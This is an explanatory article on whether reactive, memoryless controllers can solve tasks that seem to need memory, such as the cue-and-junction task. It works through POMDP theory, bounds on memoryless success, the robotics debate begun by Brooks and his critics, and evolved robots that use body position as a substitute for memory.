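# Reactive controllers and tasks that need memory: what they show about internal models and planning

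## What reactive controllers, memory and internal models are

A reactive controller is a rule that picks each action of a robot, an animal or a computer program from its current observation alone, with no memory of earlier ones. Since the 1980s, roboticists and cognitive scientists have disagreed about how much such a rule can do, and about whether an agent needs a memory, a model of its world or the ability to plan when the rule fails.

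The cue-and-junction task illustrates the disagreement. An agent stands at the start of a corridor, and a light comes on to its left in a random half of the trials and to its right in the other half. The light goes out. The agent then travels down the corridor to a junction, where it must turn to the side where the light appeared. The junction looks the same in every trial.

An agent that sees only the junction can turn left every time, turn right every time or toss a coin. Each of these rules gives the correct turn in half of the trials on average, and a short proof shows that no other rule for the junction does better. A single correct turn is therefore weak evidence of memory. The probability of ten correct turns in a row by luck is one in 1,024, so even a fairly short series of trials can distinguish memory from luck.

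To solve the task, the agent must combine its memory of the light, which determines which way to turn, with the sight of the junction, which determines when. An agent that turned as soon as the light came on would run into the corridor wall. Combining information received at different times to choose an action is called temporal integration. The junction is difficult because two situations that need different actions give the agent the same observation, a problem known as aliasing.

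### Observation, history and internal state

The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (Fox and Tishby, 2015) uses a version in which the world is in some state s at each step. The agent receives an observation o, with a probability that depends on s, and takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on s and a. In the cue-and-junction task, the state has two components, the agent's position and the side of the light. At the junction, the observation reveals the position but not the side, so the process is only partially observable.

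A policy assigns a probability to each possible action. In its most general form it may use the whole history, meaning every observation up to the present (many authors add the agent's own past actions):

π(a | o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

A reactive controller, also called a memoryless policy, uses only the last entry:

π(a | oₜ)

The definition allows a reactive controller to choose actions at random, which can help a great deal. For example, three cells might lie in a row, with food in the middle one and two end cells that look alike to the agent. An agent that always steps east reaches the food from the western cell but stays stuck against the wall in the eastern one. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between east and west at each step reaches the food from either end, in two steps on average. Fox and Tishby note that the best deterministic reactive policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best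 random one. But randomness doesn't improve the average result in the cue-and-junction task, where the agent has one attempt per trial.

A policy that consults the whole history has a practical defect: the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With ten possible observations there are 10²⁰ histories after twenty steps. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore equips the agent with a memory that summarises the history. In a simple form, such a controller has an internal state m and two rules:

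m′ = u(m, o)

a = r(m′)

The rule u updates the internal state with the new observation to give m′, and the rule r selects an action from m′. For the cue-and-junction task, m′ has to contain the side of the light and whether the junction is now in view. The update rule stores the side when the light comes on and keeps it unchanged afterwards. The read-out rule selects going straight on until the junction, then turning to the stored side. Internal state in this sense is anything inside the controller that past inputs changed and that affects later actions. A clock that only ticks is not internal state, because no input changes it. It would not help with this task either, because the time of arrival at the junction is unrelated to the side of the light.

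How much an agent loses by having no internal state depends on the task. According to Fox, the best reactive policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory, and the cue-and-junction task shows why. If the penalty for a wrong turn is 1,000 units, the reactive agent loses 500 per trial on average, while an agent that remembers the cued side loses nothing. The gap grows without limit as the penalty rises. When each observation reveals the full state of the world, the best reactive policy does as well as any policy with memory. Fox adds that in many real cases some reactive policy is optimal or close to it.

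One of his examples is a system that learned to play Atari video games from the four most recent screen frames. Whether this system is reactive depends on what counts as an observation. It is reactive if the four frames together make up one observation. If each frame is a separate observation, the system keeps the previous three in a buffer, which is internal state. An agent with a four-frame window would succeed in a very short corridor but fail in a longer one.

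The line between agent and world can also be moved. Fox and Tishby show that an agent with memory is equivalent to a reactive agent in an enlarged world. If we place the memory outside the agent, and treat writing to it as an action and reading from it as an observation, the same events follow with the same probabilities. For example, an agent that carries a slip of paper with "left" written on it is reactive if we count the paper as part of the world, but has internal state if we count it as part of the agent. In either case the paper is a trace, which we define as any lasting effect of the past, in the controller, the body or the surroundings, that can still influence an action or its outcome.

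### The belief state

An agent that cannot observe the state of the world can still have a belief state, which is the probability of each possible world state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Before the light comes on, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each side. A light on the left changes this to 1 for left and 0 for right. The corridor gives no further information about the side, so the belief stays the same until the junction, where the agent turns left. If the agent based its belief only on its view of the junction, the probabilities would be 1/2 and 1/2.

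The concept is useful when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the light appears on the correct side only 80% of the time. One flash on the left gives a belief of 0.8 for left. A second, independent flash on the left raises the odds to 0.64 against 0.04, which is a belief of about 0.94. A second flash on the right would instead cancel the first and return the belief to 1/2. A memory that stored only the latest flash would lose the evidence from the first.

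Fox and Tishby treat the belief as a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that it keeps all the information in past observations that bears on the present state of the world, so the agent can discard the rest. To compute the belief, the agent needs the probabilities that govern its world and its sensors, and the number of different beliefs it may reach can grow exponentially with time. In the plain version of the task, where the light is reliable, an agent can avoid this calculation and make the same turns by storing a single bit. Researchers disagree about whether such a bit should count as a belief, or as a model of anything.

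### Memory, world models and planning

Discussions of reactive control often conflate memory, world models and planning. Memory is internal state, as defined above. An example is a latch, a switch that stays where the last input put it. A world model, or internal model, is information, such as a map, from which one can predict what follows from an action in a given state. Planning is choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of alternatives, as a chess program does when it searches.

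Memory, internal models and planning can quite easily occur separately. The cue-and-junction task requires no storage beyond a latch that the light sets, and the latch alone does not make prediction possible. A map that the manufacturer installs in a robot can be used to predict where a left turn leads, but no past input has changed it, and the robot may never use it to compare two routes.

A program can also plan without memory, as board games show. Antikythera's *Other Minds* discusses AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which can follow a strategy over many turns without remembering it. At each turn, it can work out the possible continuations from the board, including the continuation of whatever looked best a move earlier. A chess program can likewise start its search afresh at every move. By the definition given above, such a program would be a reactive controller, provided that its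 observation includes facts that depend on earlier moves, such as the right to castle. It would also be planning, with the rules of the game as its world model. A reactive controller can therefore plan, although writers on robots often use "reactive" to mean "unplanned".

Planning requires some kind of world model because it involves comparing predictions, but a system can have a world model and not plan.

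### Where the dispute comes from

The debate over reactive control began in robotics. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) describes the earlier approach, best known from Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s. Shakey and its successors sensed their surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them, planned a path in that model, and then moved. Brooks calls this the sense-model-plan-act framework. The robots were extremely slow, even though they ran on the largest computers available and worked in rooms at least partly arranged for them. Most of the computing time went into perception and model-building.

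Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the opposite approach in the mid-1980s. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. The first robot, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with distance, added the forces up and moved in the resulting direction, which was enough to keep it clear of people walking through the laboratory. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that senses the world in the right way and often enough therefore needs no internal copy.

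This is good advice about obstacles, but the light in the cue-and-junction task has gone out by the time the agent needs it, so the agent can't sense it again. Brooks built his architecture from small finite state machines with registers and timers, and he says in *Intelligence Without Reason* that such a system can have state and need not be purely reactive. Squirt, a robot of about 50 grams, hid in the dark, waited for a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, and then set out in the direction the noise had come from. This is close to the cue-and-junction task, because something about Squirt, whether a stored number or the way its body pointed, had to preserve the direction through the silence.

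Herbert, the more instructive case, was a robot that wandered through offices, picked up empty soda cans and brought them back to where it had started. Its designers allowed it no state that lasted longer than three seconds and no internal communication between its behaviours. Herbert had to turn one way at a doorway on the way out and a different way at the same doorway on the way home, which is a clear case of aliasing. It chose between two sets of navigation rules by how far apart its fingers were, and used the rules for going home if they were closed around a can. The closed hand was the trace of the earlier event, finding a can. Brooks reports more than 100 successful pick-ups and many hours of navigation, but only one run that completed the whole sequence.

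Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory, built a map of landmarks as it explored, kept track of its own place on the map, and found the shortest way to a chosen landmark by passing a signal from node to node of the map. It had memory, a world model and a form of planning, all without a central store. Brooks cited Toto in reply to critics who accused him of rejecting every kind of representation. By his own account, he rejected only central, symbolic representations and explicit representations of goals.

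Critics of reactive control doubted that it would scale. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) centres on situation-determined behaviour, which works when the agent can perceive enough from where it stands to choose well and no available move does lasting damage. A jigsaw puzzle meets both conditions, because the player can see whether a piece fits and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Preparing tea for guests fails the first condition, since the number of cups depends on people who may not be in the kitchen. Kirsh argues that any task requiring knowledge from recall or reasoning falls outside this class. He grants that finite state machines can encode something about a simple future, but denies that this is enough once the future branches. His argument rests on everyday examples, and he concedes that he has only intuitions about whether there is time to consult memory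 in the middle of an action.

Thornton (1994), in *How Much is Enough?*, tried to quantify the objection. He imagined an agent that receives eight numbers, each from 1 to 9, giving the coordinates of four points on a grid. The agent must respond whenever the points form a rectangle. There are 9⁸ possible inputs, about 43 million (Thornton's own figure is nine times too large). No single number or small group of numbers determines the answer, so an agent that only links fixed patterns to responses needs an enormous table. Thornton concluded that the agent must compute the relation between the points, and he counted that computation as a representation.

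The example is an argument against lookup tables, but not against reactive controllers in the sense used here. The agent receives all eight numbers at once, so a circuit can compute "rectangle" from them without any memory. Much of the early debate similarly overlooks the question of what an agent must carry over from the past, because one side attacks the absence of concepts or computation while the other defends the absence of a central model. Brooks wrote in 1991 that nobody could yet say that either his own methods or the symbolic ones would scale, although he expected his approach to eventually cover all of intelligence.

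Three views remain on whether controllers need memory or internal models. The first is that memory is indispensable, because in tasks such as the cue-and-junction task the current observation lacks the information needed to choose the right action. The second is that an agent's body and surroundings can substitute for memory, so that a reactive controller succeeds where one would have expected it to fail. Experiments by the roboticist Stefano Nolfi suggest this. The third is that every successful controller has a model of its world, whether or not anyone built one into it. The best-known support for this view is the good regulator theorem of cybernetics.

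## The case that some tasks cannot be solved without memory

The view that memory is indispensable rests on a short proof about the junction. Let C be the side of the light, o the agent's observation at the junction and a its turn. A reactive controller makes the turn a with probability π(a | o). The side of the light does not appear in this expression, so two trials with the same o have the same probabilities for a, whatever happened earlier:

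P(a | o, C) = π(a | o)

Given the current observation, a reactive controller's action is independent of the past. A coin toss inside the controller doesn't change this, because the coin is also independent of the light. Fox and Tishby state the general principle that if an agent has no information about an event, its actions are independent of that event, and it may perform worse than it could have with that information.

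Now suppose that this one turn decides the trial, and that the agent succeeds if a matches C. For a given o, its chance of success is a weighted average of P(left | o) and P(right | o), with its own turning probabilities as the weights. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers. Over all possible observations, therefore,

P(success) ≤ Σₒ P(o) · max P(C | o)

where the maximum is over the two sides. An agent reaches this bound if it always turns to the likelier side for the observation in front of it.

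In the cue-and-junction task, the junction always looks the same, and each side is correct with probability 1/2. An agent that turns left with probability p succeeds with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 for every p. If the lamp still glowed faintly at the junction in a fifth of the trials, the bound would rise to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/2, or 60%. The same limit applies to any controller that receives only the view of the junction, whether it is a single wire or a neural network with a billion connections.

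### Luck and solution

An agent that always turns left succeeds in half of its trials without solving the task. Such luck is rarer on longer courses if each junction has its own independent light. A reactive agent then passes all m junctions with probability (1/2)ᵐ, which is one in 32 for five junctions and about one in a million for twenty. The lights must be independent because, if a single light determined the correct turn at all twenty junctions, an agent that always turned left would complete the course in half of its trials.

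The best of many candidates can also get a perfect score by luck. If 1,024 agents choose each turn by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one makes ten correct turns out of ten is about 63%. Anyone who evolves or trains thousands of controllers and keeps the best one should therefore test it again on fresh trials.

A good test uses both cues in random order, runs many trials and reports the results for each cue separately, because an overall score can mislead. If the light is on the left in 90% of the trials, an agent that always turns left scores 90% overall, but 100% after a left light and 0% after a right one. At a junction that gives no information about which light was on, a reactive agent turns left with the same probability p after either light. Its two success rates are therefore p and 1 − p, which add up to 100% whatever the mix of trials. A sum reliably above 100% means that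 the turn depends on the light.

The number of trials matters most when the agent is only slightly better than chance. An agent that chooses turns by coin toss gets six or more right out of ten in about 38% of tests, but 60 or more right out of 100 in only about 3%. An agent that keeps up a 60% success rate over a thousand trials almost certainly has some information about the light, but it has not solved the task, which requires a success rate close to 100% after each cue.

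### Nine unreliable cues

When a single reliable light shows the correct side, an agent only has to remember it. Temporal integration is more demanding because the agent must combine evidence that arrives over time. Suppose that nine lights come on one after another along the corridor, and each is on the correct side with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Only the ninth is still visible at the junction. A reactive agent can do no better than follow it, and succeeds 60% of the time. If the ninth light has also gone out, its success rate drops to 50%.

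An agent that counts the lights and turns to the side with the majority succeeds whenever at least five of the nine are correct:

Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.73

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k lights out of nine. No other rule does better. Each light on the left multiplies the odds in favour of left by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each light on the right divides them by 1.5, so the side with more lights is always likelier. A lead of one light gives a belief of 0.6 for that side, a lead of three gives about 0.77, and all nine lights on one side give about 0.97.

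A latch that stores only the latest light does no better here, since it also succeeds 60% of the time. The agent needs a running count, adding one for each light on the left and subtracting one for each light on the right. Even with a perfect count, it fails in about 27% of trials because most of the lights in those trials are on the wrong side. A success rate of about 73% is therefore the best possible in this task, although the same rate could indicate faulty memory in another task.

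### Windows of recent observations

Some controllers keep a fixed window of recent observations, such as the Atari program's four screen frames. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling observe in *Learning Policies with External Memory* that this can be quite effective for many problems. They distinguish such a window from a memory of limited size that can hold an event from arbitrarily long ago.

In the corridor, if the agent reaches the junction n steps after the light, the window must hold n + 1 observations to include both the light and the junction. If it holds one fewer, it no longer includes the light, so its contents at the junction are identical in every trial and success falls from 100% to 50%. The proof above then applies, with the contents of the window in place of o. With nine unreliable lights, success falls gradually as the window shrinks. A majority count is right about 71% of the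 time over the last seven lights, 68% over the last five, and 65% over the last three.

A one-bit latch works for a corridor of any length, but any fixed window is too short for some corridors. Peshkin and colleagues give a similar example, the load-unload problem, in which a cart travels back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot observe whether it is loaded. One bit of memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left.

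The cue must fall inside the window unless something else in the window depends on it, such as the agent's own recent actions, if the window records them. For example, an agent that walked down the corridor differently after a left light could tell from its recorded steps which side the light was on.

### How far a reactive controller can fall short

The bound above applies to one decisive choice. When an agent makes many choices, its actions also affect which situations it meets later, and randomness begins to matter. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a very small example. The world has two states that look identical to the agent, and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the world to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the world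 where it is. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other.

The table gives the results for R = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, so each payoff counts for 10% less than the one before it.

| Policy | Payoffs | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and chooses correctly | +10 at every step | 100 |
| Alternates between the two actions | at worst −10 once, then +10 at every step | 80 |
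| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 per step on average | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | at best +10 once, then −10 at every step | −80 |

An agent that always takes the same action can succeed only once, because that success moves the world to the state where the action is wrong. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin can keep succeeding. All the gaps in the table grow in proportion to R, and Singh and colleagues use this to show that neither the gain from randomness nor the loss from a hidden state has an upper limit. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that every POMDP has an optimal memoryless policy with only limited randomness.

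The coin provides no information about the state, and the agent's choices are still right only half the time. Randomness improves the result because it changes how often the agent is in each of the two states. Singh and colleagues point out that any change of policy can have this effect when observations are ambiguous. P(C | o) in the bound then depends partly on the agent's behaviour. The cue-and-junction task is different because no action can change which side the light was on.

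The alternating policy is not reactive, since it depends on the time as well as the observation, and Singh and colleagues exclude it because it requires a memory of the time elapsed. But a clock would be enough, and its ticking does not depend on any input. If the first action is wrong, the state does not change, so the second action is right, and every later action is right too. The agent solves the problem by controlling the state, without ever learning it from its sensors. This approach would not work if the task depended on a light that had already gone out, because the agent cannot control a past signal.

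Another of their examples closely resembles the junction. Chance sends the agent to one of two identical-looking states with equal probability. One action has a payoff of 100 in the first state and −100 in the second, and the other action's payoffs are reversed. Every reactive policy, random or not, averages zero at this choice. A policy that is better in one state is worse in the other, so no reactive policy is best in both. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies by their average payoff per step.

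### Ordinary tasks and the search for good policies

Examples built to make reactive control fail don't show how much it loses on ordinary tasks. The computer scientist Michael Littman investigated this in 1994 with gridworlds, simple maps on which an agent moves from cell to cell. *Learning in a State of Confusion* (Crook and Hayes, 2003) describes his approach. He called a policy satisficing if it reaches the goal from every starting cell. An optimal memoryless policy is one that takes the fewest total steps, summed over all starting cells, of any memoryless policy.

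One of his maps was a nine-by-six grid with obstacles. The agent sees only the eight cells around it, and one view occurs in three places. The agent should go north in one place and south in another, and either direction works in the third. The optimal memoryless policy goes north in all three. It needs 416 steps in total, compared with 404 for a policy that knows its exact position, so the aliasing adds only 3%. A wrong step on this map leads to a detour, whereas a wrong turn in the cue-and-junction task ends the trial.

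Crook and Hayes then tested whether learning algorithms find this policy. They trained four algorithms on the map, running each 100 times for a million steps. When the agent knew its exact position, all four soon learned the optimal route. With only the local view, two algorithms, which updated each estimate from the next one alone, never found the optimal memoryless policy. After a million steps, 36 of one algorithm's 100 policies and 19 of the other's still failed to reach the goal from some starting cells. The other two algorithms, which passed each reward back over a longer run of earlier choices, came close to the optimum, one in fewer than 100,000 steps.

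Steven Whitehead designed a corridor in which the correct action is to go right in every cell. Two of its cells look alike, one near the goal and one far from it. An algorithm that stores one value for both will overrate the far cell, and an agent next to the far cell may turn back towards it. Yet the simple reactive policy of always going right is perfect for this corridor. An agent's failure to learn a task without memory therefore does not prove that the task requires memory.

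Finding the best reactive policy is hard even with a complete description of the world. With 30 possible views and four actions, there are 4³⁰ deterministic policies, about a billion billion. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, credit Littman's 1994 paper and earlier work with showing that finding the best one is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Vlassis and colleagues prove that finding the best randomized policy is at least as hard, even for an agent that observes nothing.

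Their proof relies on an agent's difficulty in avoiding its last choice when it can't remember it. At each step, the agent can move to any node in a network, but it is penalized if it picks the node it is on or a neighbour of that node. It must use the same probabilities at every step. Its best strategy is to choose evenly among the largest set of nodes in which no two are neighbours, and finding that set is an NP-complete problem. If the nodes are the corners of a cube, for instance, the largest such set has four corners, so the agent is penalized at one step in four on average. An agent that remembered its last choice could alternate between two opposite corners and avoid any penalty after the first step.

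These results concern how hard it is to find a policy, so they are not evidence that a task needs memory. According to *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), finding the best policy of any kind for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. A small fixed memory doesn't remove the difficulty either. *My Brain is Full* (2013) treats a controller with a fixed number of memory states as a memoryless controller in a larger world, so the same hardness results apply to it. An argument that memory is necessary has to rest on what information the agent has, as the proof about the junction does.

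### Thornton's statistical argument

Thornton took another approach to the limits of reactive control, classifying tasks by how many input values an agent must consider together. In his simplest example, the output copies the third of five binary inputs, and a single wire is enough. In another, the output is 1 if an even number of inputs 5 to 8 are 1. The output cannot be determined from any three of them, but Thornton accepted that a fixed logic circuit can compute it. The rectangle task was his example of a relation with too many separate cases to list. He concluded that an agent needs a distinct detector for every significant relationship in its surroundings, and that purely reactive agents can therefore cope with only the most primitive ones.

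His numerical argument is weaker than he believed. He estimated that well over a million inputs satisfy his rectangle rule, but the rule checks whether the two values in each of four separate pairs are equal. One value in each pair determines the other, so 9⁴, or 6,561, inputs satisfy the rule. A table of that size was small even in 1994. Larger examples would repair the argument, but only as an argument against lookup tables.

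The argument also has little bearing on memory. If we put the entire history of a cue-and-junction trial into one long input, the correct turn depends on a single value, the side of the light. By Thornton's classification, this is the easiest kind of task. If we remove the history, no combination of the remaining inputs predicts the turn. The difficulty depends on whether the agent still has the relevant input, which Thornton's analysis assumes. If the four inputs in his even-number task arrived one at a time, the agent would need memory, but only a single bit that it flipped at each 1.

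Thornton addressed memory more directly with an imaginary robot that hangs up raincoats left over the backs of chairs. The robot drives under a chair and feels the coat drag across its upper sensors. To avoid pulling the chair over, it has to compare the drag at the coat's front and back edges, which it feels at different times. This would be temporal integration, unless the robot were long enough to touch both edges at once. Thornton did not describe an experiment with such a robot, and he acknowledged that his general case still needed a firm theoretical footing.

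### The hidden premise

The proof about the junction starts with the agent already there, and assumes that neither what the agent observes nor the outcome of a turn depends on the light. This assumption needs a defence because even a reactive agent can respond to the light while it is on, and that response could affect what happens at the junction. More precisely, the proof assumes that no policy available to the agent can make the later observation or the outcome carry information about the light.

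In mathematical terms, the premise imposes two conditions. The junction observation must have the same probabilities after a left light as after a right one, whatever policy the agent follows:

P(o | C = left) = P(o | C = right)

In addition, given o and a, the probability of ending up in the left arm must not depend on the light. This second condition matters because an agent might choose "straight on" in every trial and still drift into different arms, depending on where it stood or which way it faced. If both conditions hold, a reactive agent ends up in the left arm with the same probability q after either light. Its success rate is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is again 1/2.

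An experimenter can guarantee the premise by holding the agent still while the light is on, then placing it at the junction in the same position every time. The premise also holds in a computer test where the agent watches a sequence of images and cannot act until the last one. It can fail for a robot that moves freely, because a robot that swerves towards the light may still be closer to that wall when it reaches the junction. Some reactive robots succeed this way.

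Success above the bound therefore proves that some trace of the light influenced the final turn. That trace could be in the agent's body or surroundings rather than in the controller, unless the experiment has ruled those out.

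## The case that reactive agents can do without internal memory

A reactive robot can solve the cue-and-junction task if it moves towards the light while the light is on and then follows the nearer wall. After a light on the left, it follows the left wall and turns left where that wall bends at the junction. It needs no internal record of the light, because its position between the walls depends on which side the light was on.

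In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, Ziemke and Thieme evolved a robot that behaved this way, rather than designing it. They simulated a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, with eight infrared distance sensors and two light sensors, in a T-shaped maze that matches the cue-and-junction task. An evolutionary algorithm started from 100 neural networks and, for 1,000 generations, copied the better ones with random changes. The starting position, heading and place of the light varied, and the simulator added noise to the sensors and motors. The networks could change their own connections during a trial, which would have served as a memory, but the successful network never did, so the same rule linked its sensors to its motors throughout. After a left light, the robot followed the left wall to the goal. After a right light, it drove on until it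 faced the far wall of the junction and turned right there.

When Ziemke and Thieme reversed the task, so that the robot had to turn away from the light, the network they describe did change its connections after a light on the right. But the reversed task might not need memory, because a robot could instead swerve away from the light and follow the opposite wall.

### How acting changes what an agent senses

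The general argument concerns the loop between action and observation. Let x be the agent's position and heading, and c whatever cue is present at that moment. The observation depends on both, the action depends only on the observation, and the next position depends on the present position and the action:

o = h(x, c)

a = r(o)

x′ = f(x, a)

Putting the three together gives

x′ = f(x, r(h(x, c)))

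This has the same form as the update rule for internal state, m′ = u(m, o). The agent's position can therefore replace m while the controller r remains reactive, provided that the position affects a later observation or the result of a later action.

Nolfi (2002) argued in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* that reactive agents can solve relatively complex tasks without internal state by coordinating perception and action. He described four ways. An agent can seek out observations that are free of aliasing and avoid ambiguous ones. It can also favour situations in which the observations that need different responses overlap less. If it behaves in a regular way, its sensor readings may indirectly carry information about its surroundings. For a robot that always approaches the light, for example, the nearness of the left wall carries such information. Finally, a long sequence of sensing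 and moving can produce useful behaviour that no single response contains.

One of his experiments illustrates the last of these. A Khepera had to find a cylinder in a walled arena of 60 by 35 centimetres and stay close to it. Nolfi later explained in *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* that this is harder than it sounds because the infrared readings near a wall and near a cylinder largely overlap, so the robot can't reliably tell the two apart from a single reading. He evolved controllers, scoring them by how long they kept the robot near the cylinder, and every repetition of the experiment produced a solution. The robots turned away from the side where sensors were active, backed away from anything directly in front, and otherwise drove forward.

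These rules work because the same turn has different consequences near different objects. Beside a cylinder, a left turn leads to a sensor reading that triggers a right turn, which leads to another left turn, so the robot swings back and forth and stays where it is. Beside a wall, a left turn leads to a reading that triggers another left turn, and the robot keeps turning until the way ahead is clear and it drives off. The robot therefore behaves differently near walls and cylinders, although no part of its controller classifies them.

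The experiment is good evidence that movement can resolve an ambiguous view, but weaker evidence about memory, because the cylinder can still be sensed, unlike the light in the cue-and-junction task. A simulated finger that Nolfi describes in the same work is more relevant to memory. The finger had touch and joint-position sensors, and it had to tell cubes from spheres of various sizes. It evolved to sweep across each object from left to right, sliding off the spheres and getting stuck in a corner of the cubes, so its joints ended up in clearly different positions. The joint sensors could detect this final posture, which carried a trace of the whole contact.

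Nolfi set limits on the argument. In his 2002 article, he placed many intermediate cases between purely reactive and purely representational agents. He discussed in particular agents whose internal state encodes their earlier actions, which can indirectly carry information about the world if the agents behave regularly. He also noted that success in the cylinder task depends on fine details, such as how sharply the robot turns at a given reading, because small differences accumulate and can destroy the back-and-forth movement. A verbal statement of the four rules is therefore not enough to build a working robot.

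### Inverted vision

In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005) challenged intuitions about reactive control more directly. They gave a simple simulated agent a reactive controller and two tasks that seem, to an outside observer, to require internal state: orienting itself by sight under sensory inversion, and discriminating between objects.

Inverted vision swaps left and right, so an object on the left stimulates the sensors on the right. An agent that has to work with both normal and inverted vision must therefore respond to the same sensor reading with opposite movements, depending on which kind of vision it has. The obvious solution is to make a trial movement, use its effect to tell whether vision is inverted, and remember the answer.

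A toy rule, much simpler than an evolved controller, shows how an agent can avoid this. Suppose the agent moves along a line and can see ten steps to either side. It stays put if the object is straight ahead, takes one step to the right if it sees the object anywhere else, and jumps fifteen steps to the left if it sees nothing. If the object starts four steps to its right, the agent reaches it in four steps. If the object starts four steps to its left, the agent first moves away from it. After seven steps the object is eleven steps away and out of view, so the agent jumps left, lands four steps to the left of the object, and walks to it. Inverting the agent's vision makes no difference, because the rule doesn't depend on which side the object appears. The agent always ends up in front of an object that was in view at the start, without ever finding out whether its vision is inverted.

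To explain their agent's success, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo studied both its instantaneous responses and how its behaviour unfolded over time. They concluded that the agent's recent history of interaction with its surroundings helps to generate its behaviour, and that embodied behaviour has properties one cannot deduce directly from the controller alone. In the equations above, the rule r is only one of three functions that determine the next position, so changing f or h can change the behaviour completely. For example, the behaviour of a robot that follows the rule "turn towards the nearer wall" depends on the past in a corridor wide enough to swerve in, but not in one exactly as wide as the robot.

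Their second task belongs to a line of work on telling objects apart by moving. In a well-known example, *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer evolved an artificial nervous system that caught circular objects and avoided diamond-shaped ones. A review of such experiments, *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012), argues that agents simplify the problem by moving in ways that produce well-structured sensory input. It acknowledges that the discrimination tasks were of limited complexity.

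*Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (Garner and Egbert, 2022) extends the argument from memory to prediction. In its simulations, a two-wheeled robot had to approach a light while its own motors interfered with its light sensors. The evolved controllers tended to control the interference by regulating their movements, and some depended on the interference, although the experiment also allowed them to predict it and subtract it. Their networks had internal state, so the result does not concern reactive controllers, but it shows that an agent can deal with a disturbance by changing its behaviour rather than by calculating the disturbance.

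### Position as a counter

The task with nine unreliable lights seems to be a harder case for a reactive agent, because it requires a running count rather than a single swerve. Each light is on the correct side with probability 0.6, and an agent with an internal counter succeeds in about 73% of trials. But suppose that a reactive agent is free to move sideways in a wide corridor. It starts in the middle and follows two rules:

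- While a light is on, take one step sideways towards it.
- At the junction, turn towards the nearer wall.

If the lights come on in the order left, right, left, left, right, left, right, right, left, the agent ends one step to the left of the middle and turns left, the majority side with five of the nine lights. The agent's distance from the middle always equals the lead of one side over the other, and since nine is an odd number, it never finishes exactly in the middle. It makes the same choices as the agent with the internal counter, so it also succeeds in about 73% of trials.

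This result is consistent with the upper limit on a reactive agent's success. That limit is the probability that the likelier side is correct, averaged over everything the agent might observe at the junction. The agent now observes its distance from the walls as well as the junction, and that distance gives information about which side is correct.

| Steps from the middle at the junction | Share of trials | Probability that the nearer wall is on the correct side |
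|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 60% |
| 3 | 33% | 77% |
| 5 | 18% | 88% |
| 7 | 6% | 94% |
| 9 | 1% | 97% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, is 73%, which is exactly the agent's limit. The 50% limit applies to an agent that sees the same view at the junction in every trial, whichever side is correct. This agent's view tends to differ with the correct side, because it is more likely to arrive near the left wall when left is correct.

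The agent does not even need to sense the walls if the shape of the corridor determines which arm it enters. Suppose a wedge at the end of the corridor deflects anything that hits it to the nearer side. An agent that drives straight ahead will then enter the left arm if it arrives left of the middle. Its observation and action at the junction are the same in every trial, but the result of the action depends on its position.

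The corridor's width limits how large a lead the agent's position can record. If there is room for only one step on each side of the middle, and the agent stays where it is when a wall blocks its next step, its success rate falls to about 63% (assuming that it tosses a coin when it finishes in the middle). Room for two steps raises this to about 71%. Five steps on each side are enough for the full 73%, because a lead of six can't be overturned with only three lights to come. Even in a wide corridor, the success rate would fall to about 69% if one sideways step in ten went the wrong way.

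### Four destinations

Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, tested the limits of this strategy in a more demanding maze. A corridor with two green markers led to a junction, and each arm led to a second junction, giving four possible destinations. The first marker indicated the correct turn at the first junction, and the second marker indicated the correct turn at the second. A robot that always drove to the same destination would succeed in a quarter of the trials.

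The robot was a simulated MarXbot, 17 centimetres across, with infrared sensors, a rotating distance scanner and a camera. Its starting position, its heading and the length of the corridors varied. Carvalho and Nolfi evolved three types of controller, ten times each, and tested the best robots in 600 further trials. The best reactive controller, in which the sensors connected directly to the motors, reached the correct destination in 71.7% of trials. The best controller with internal neurons that retained some of their earlier activity reached it in 92.8%. Adding connections among those neurons gave 96.3%, which was not significantly better.

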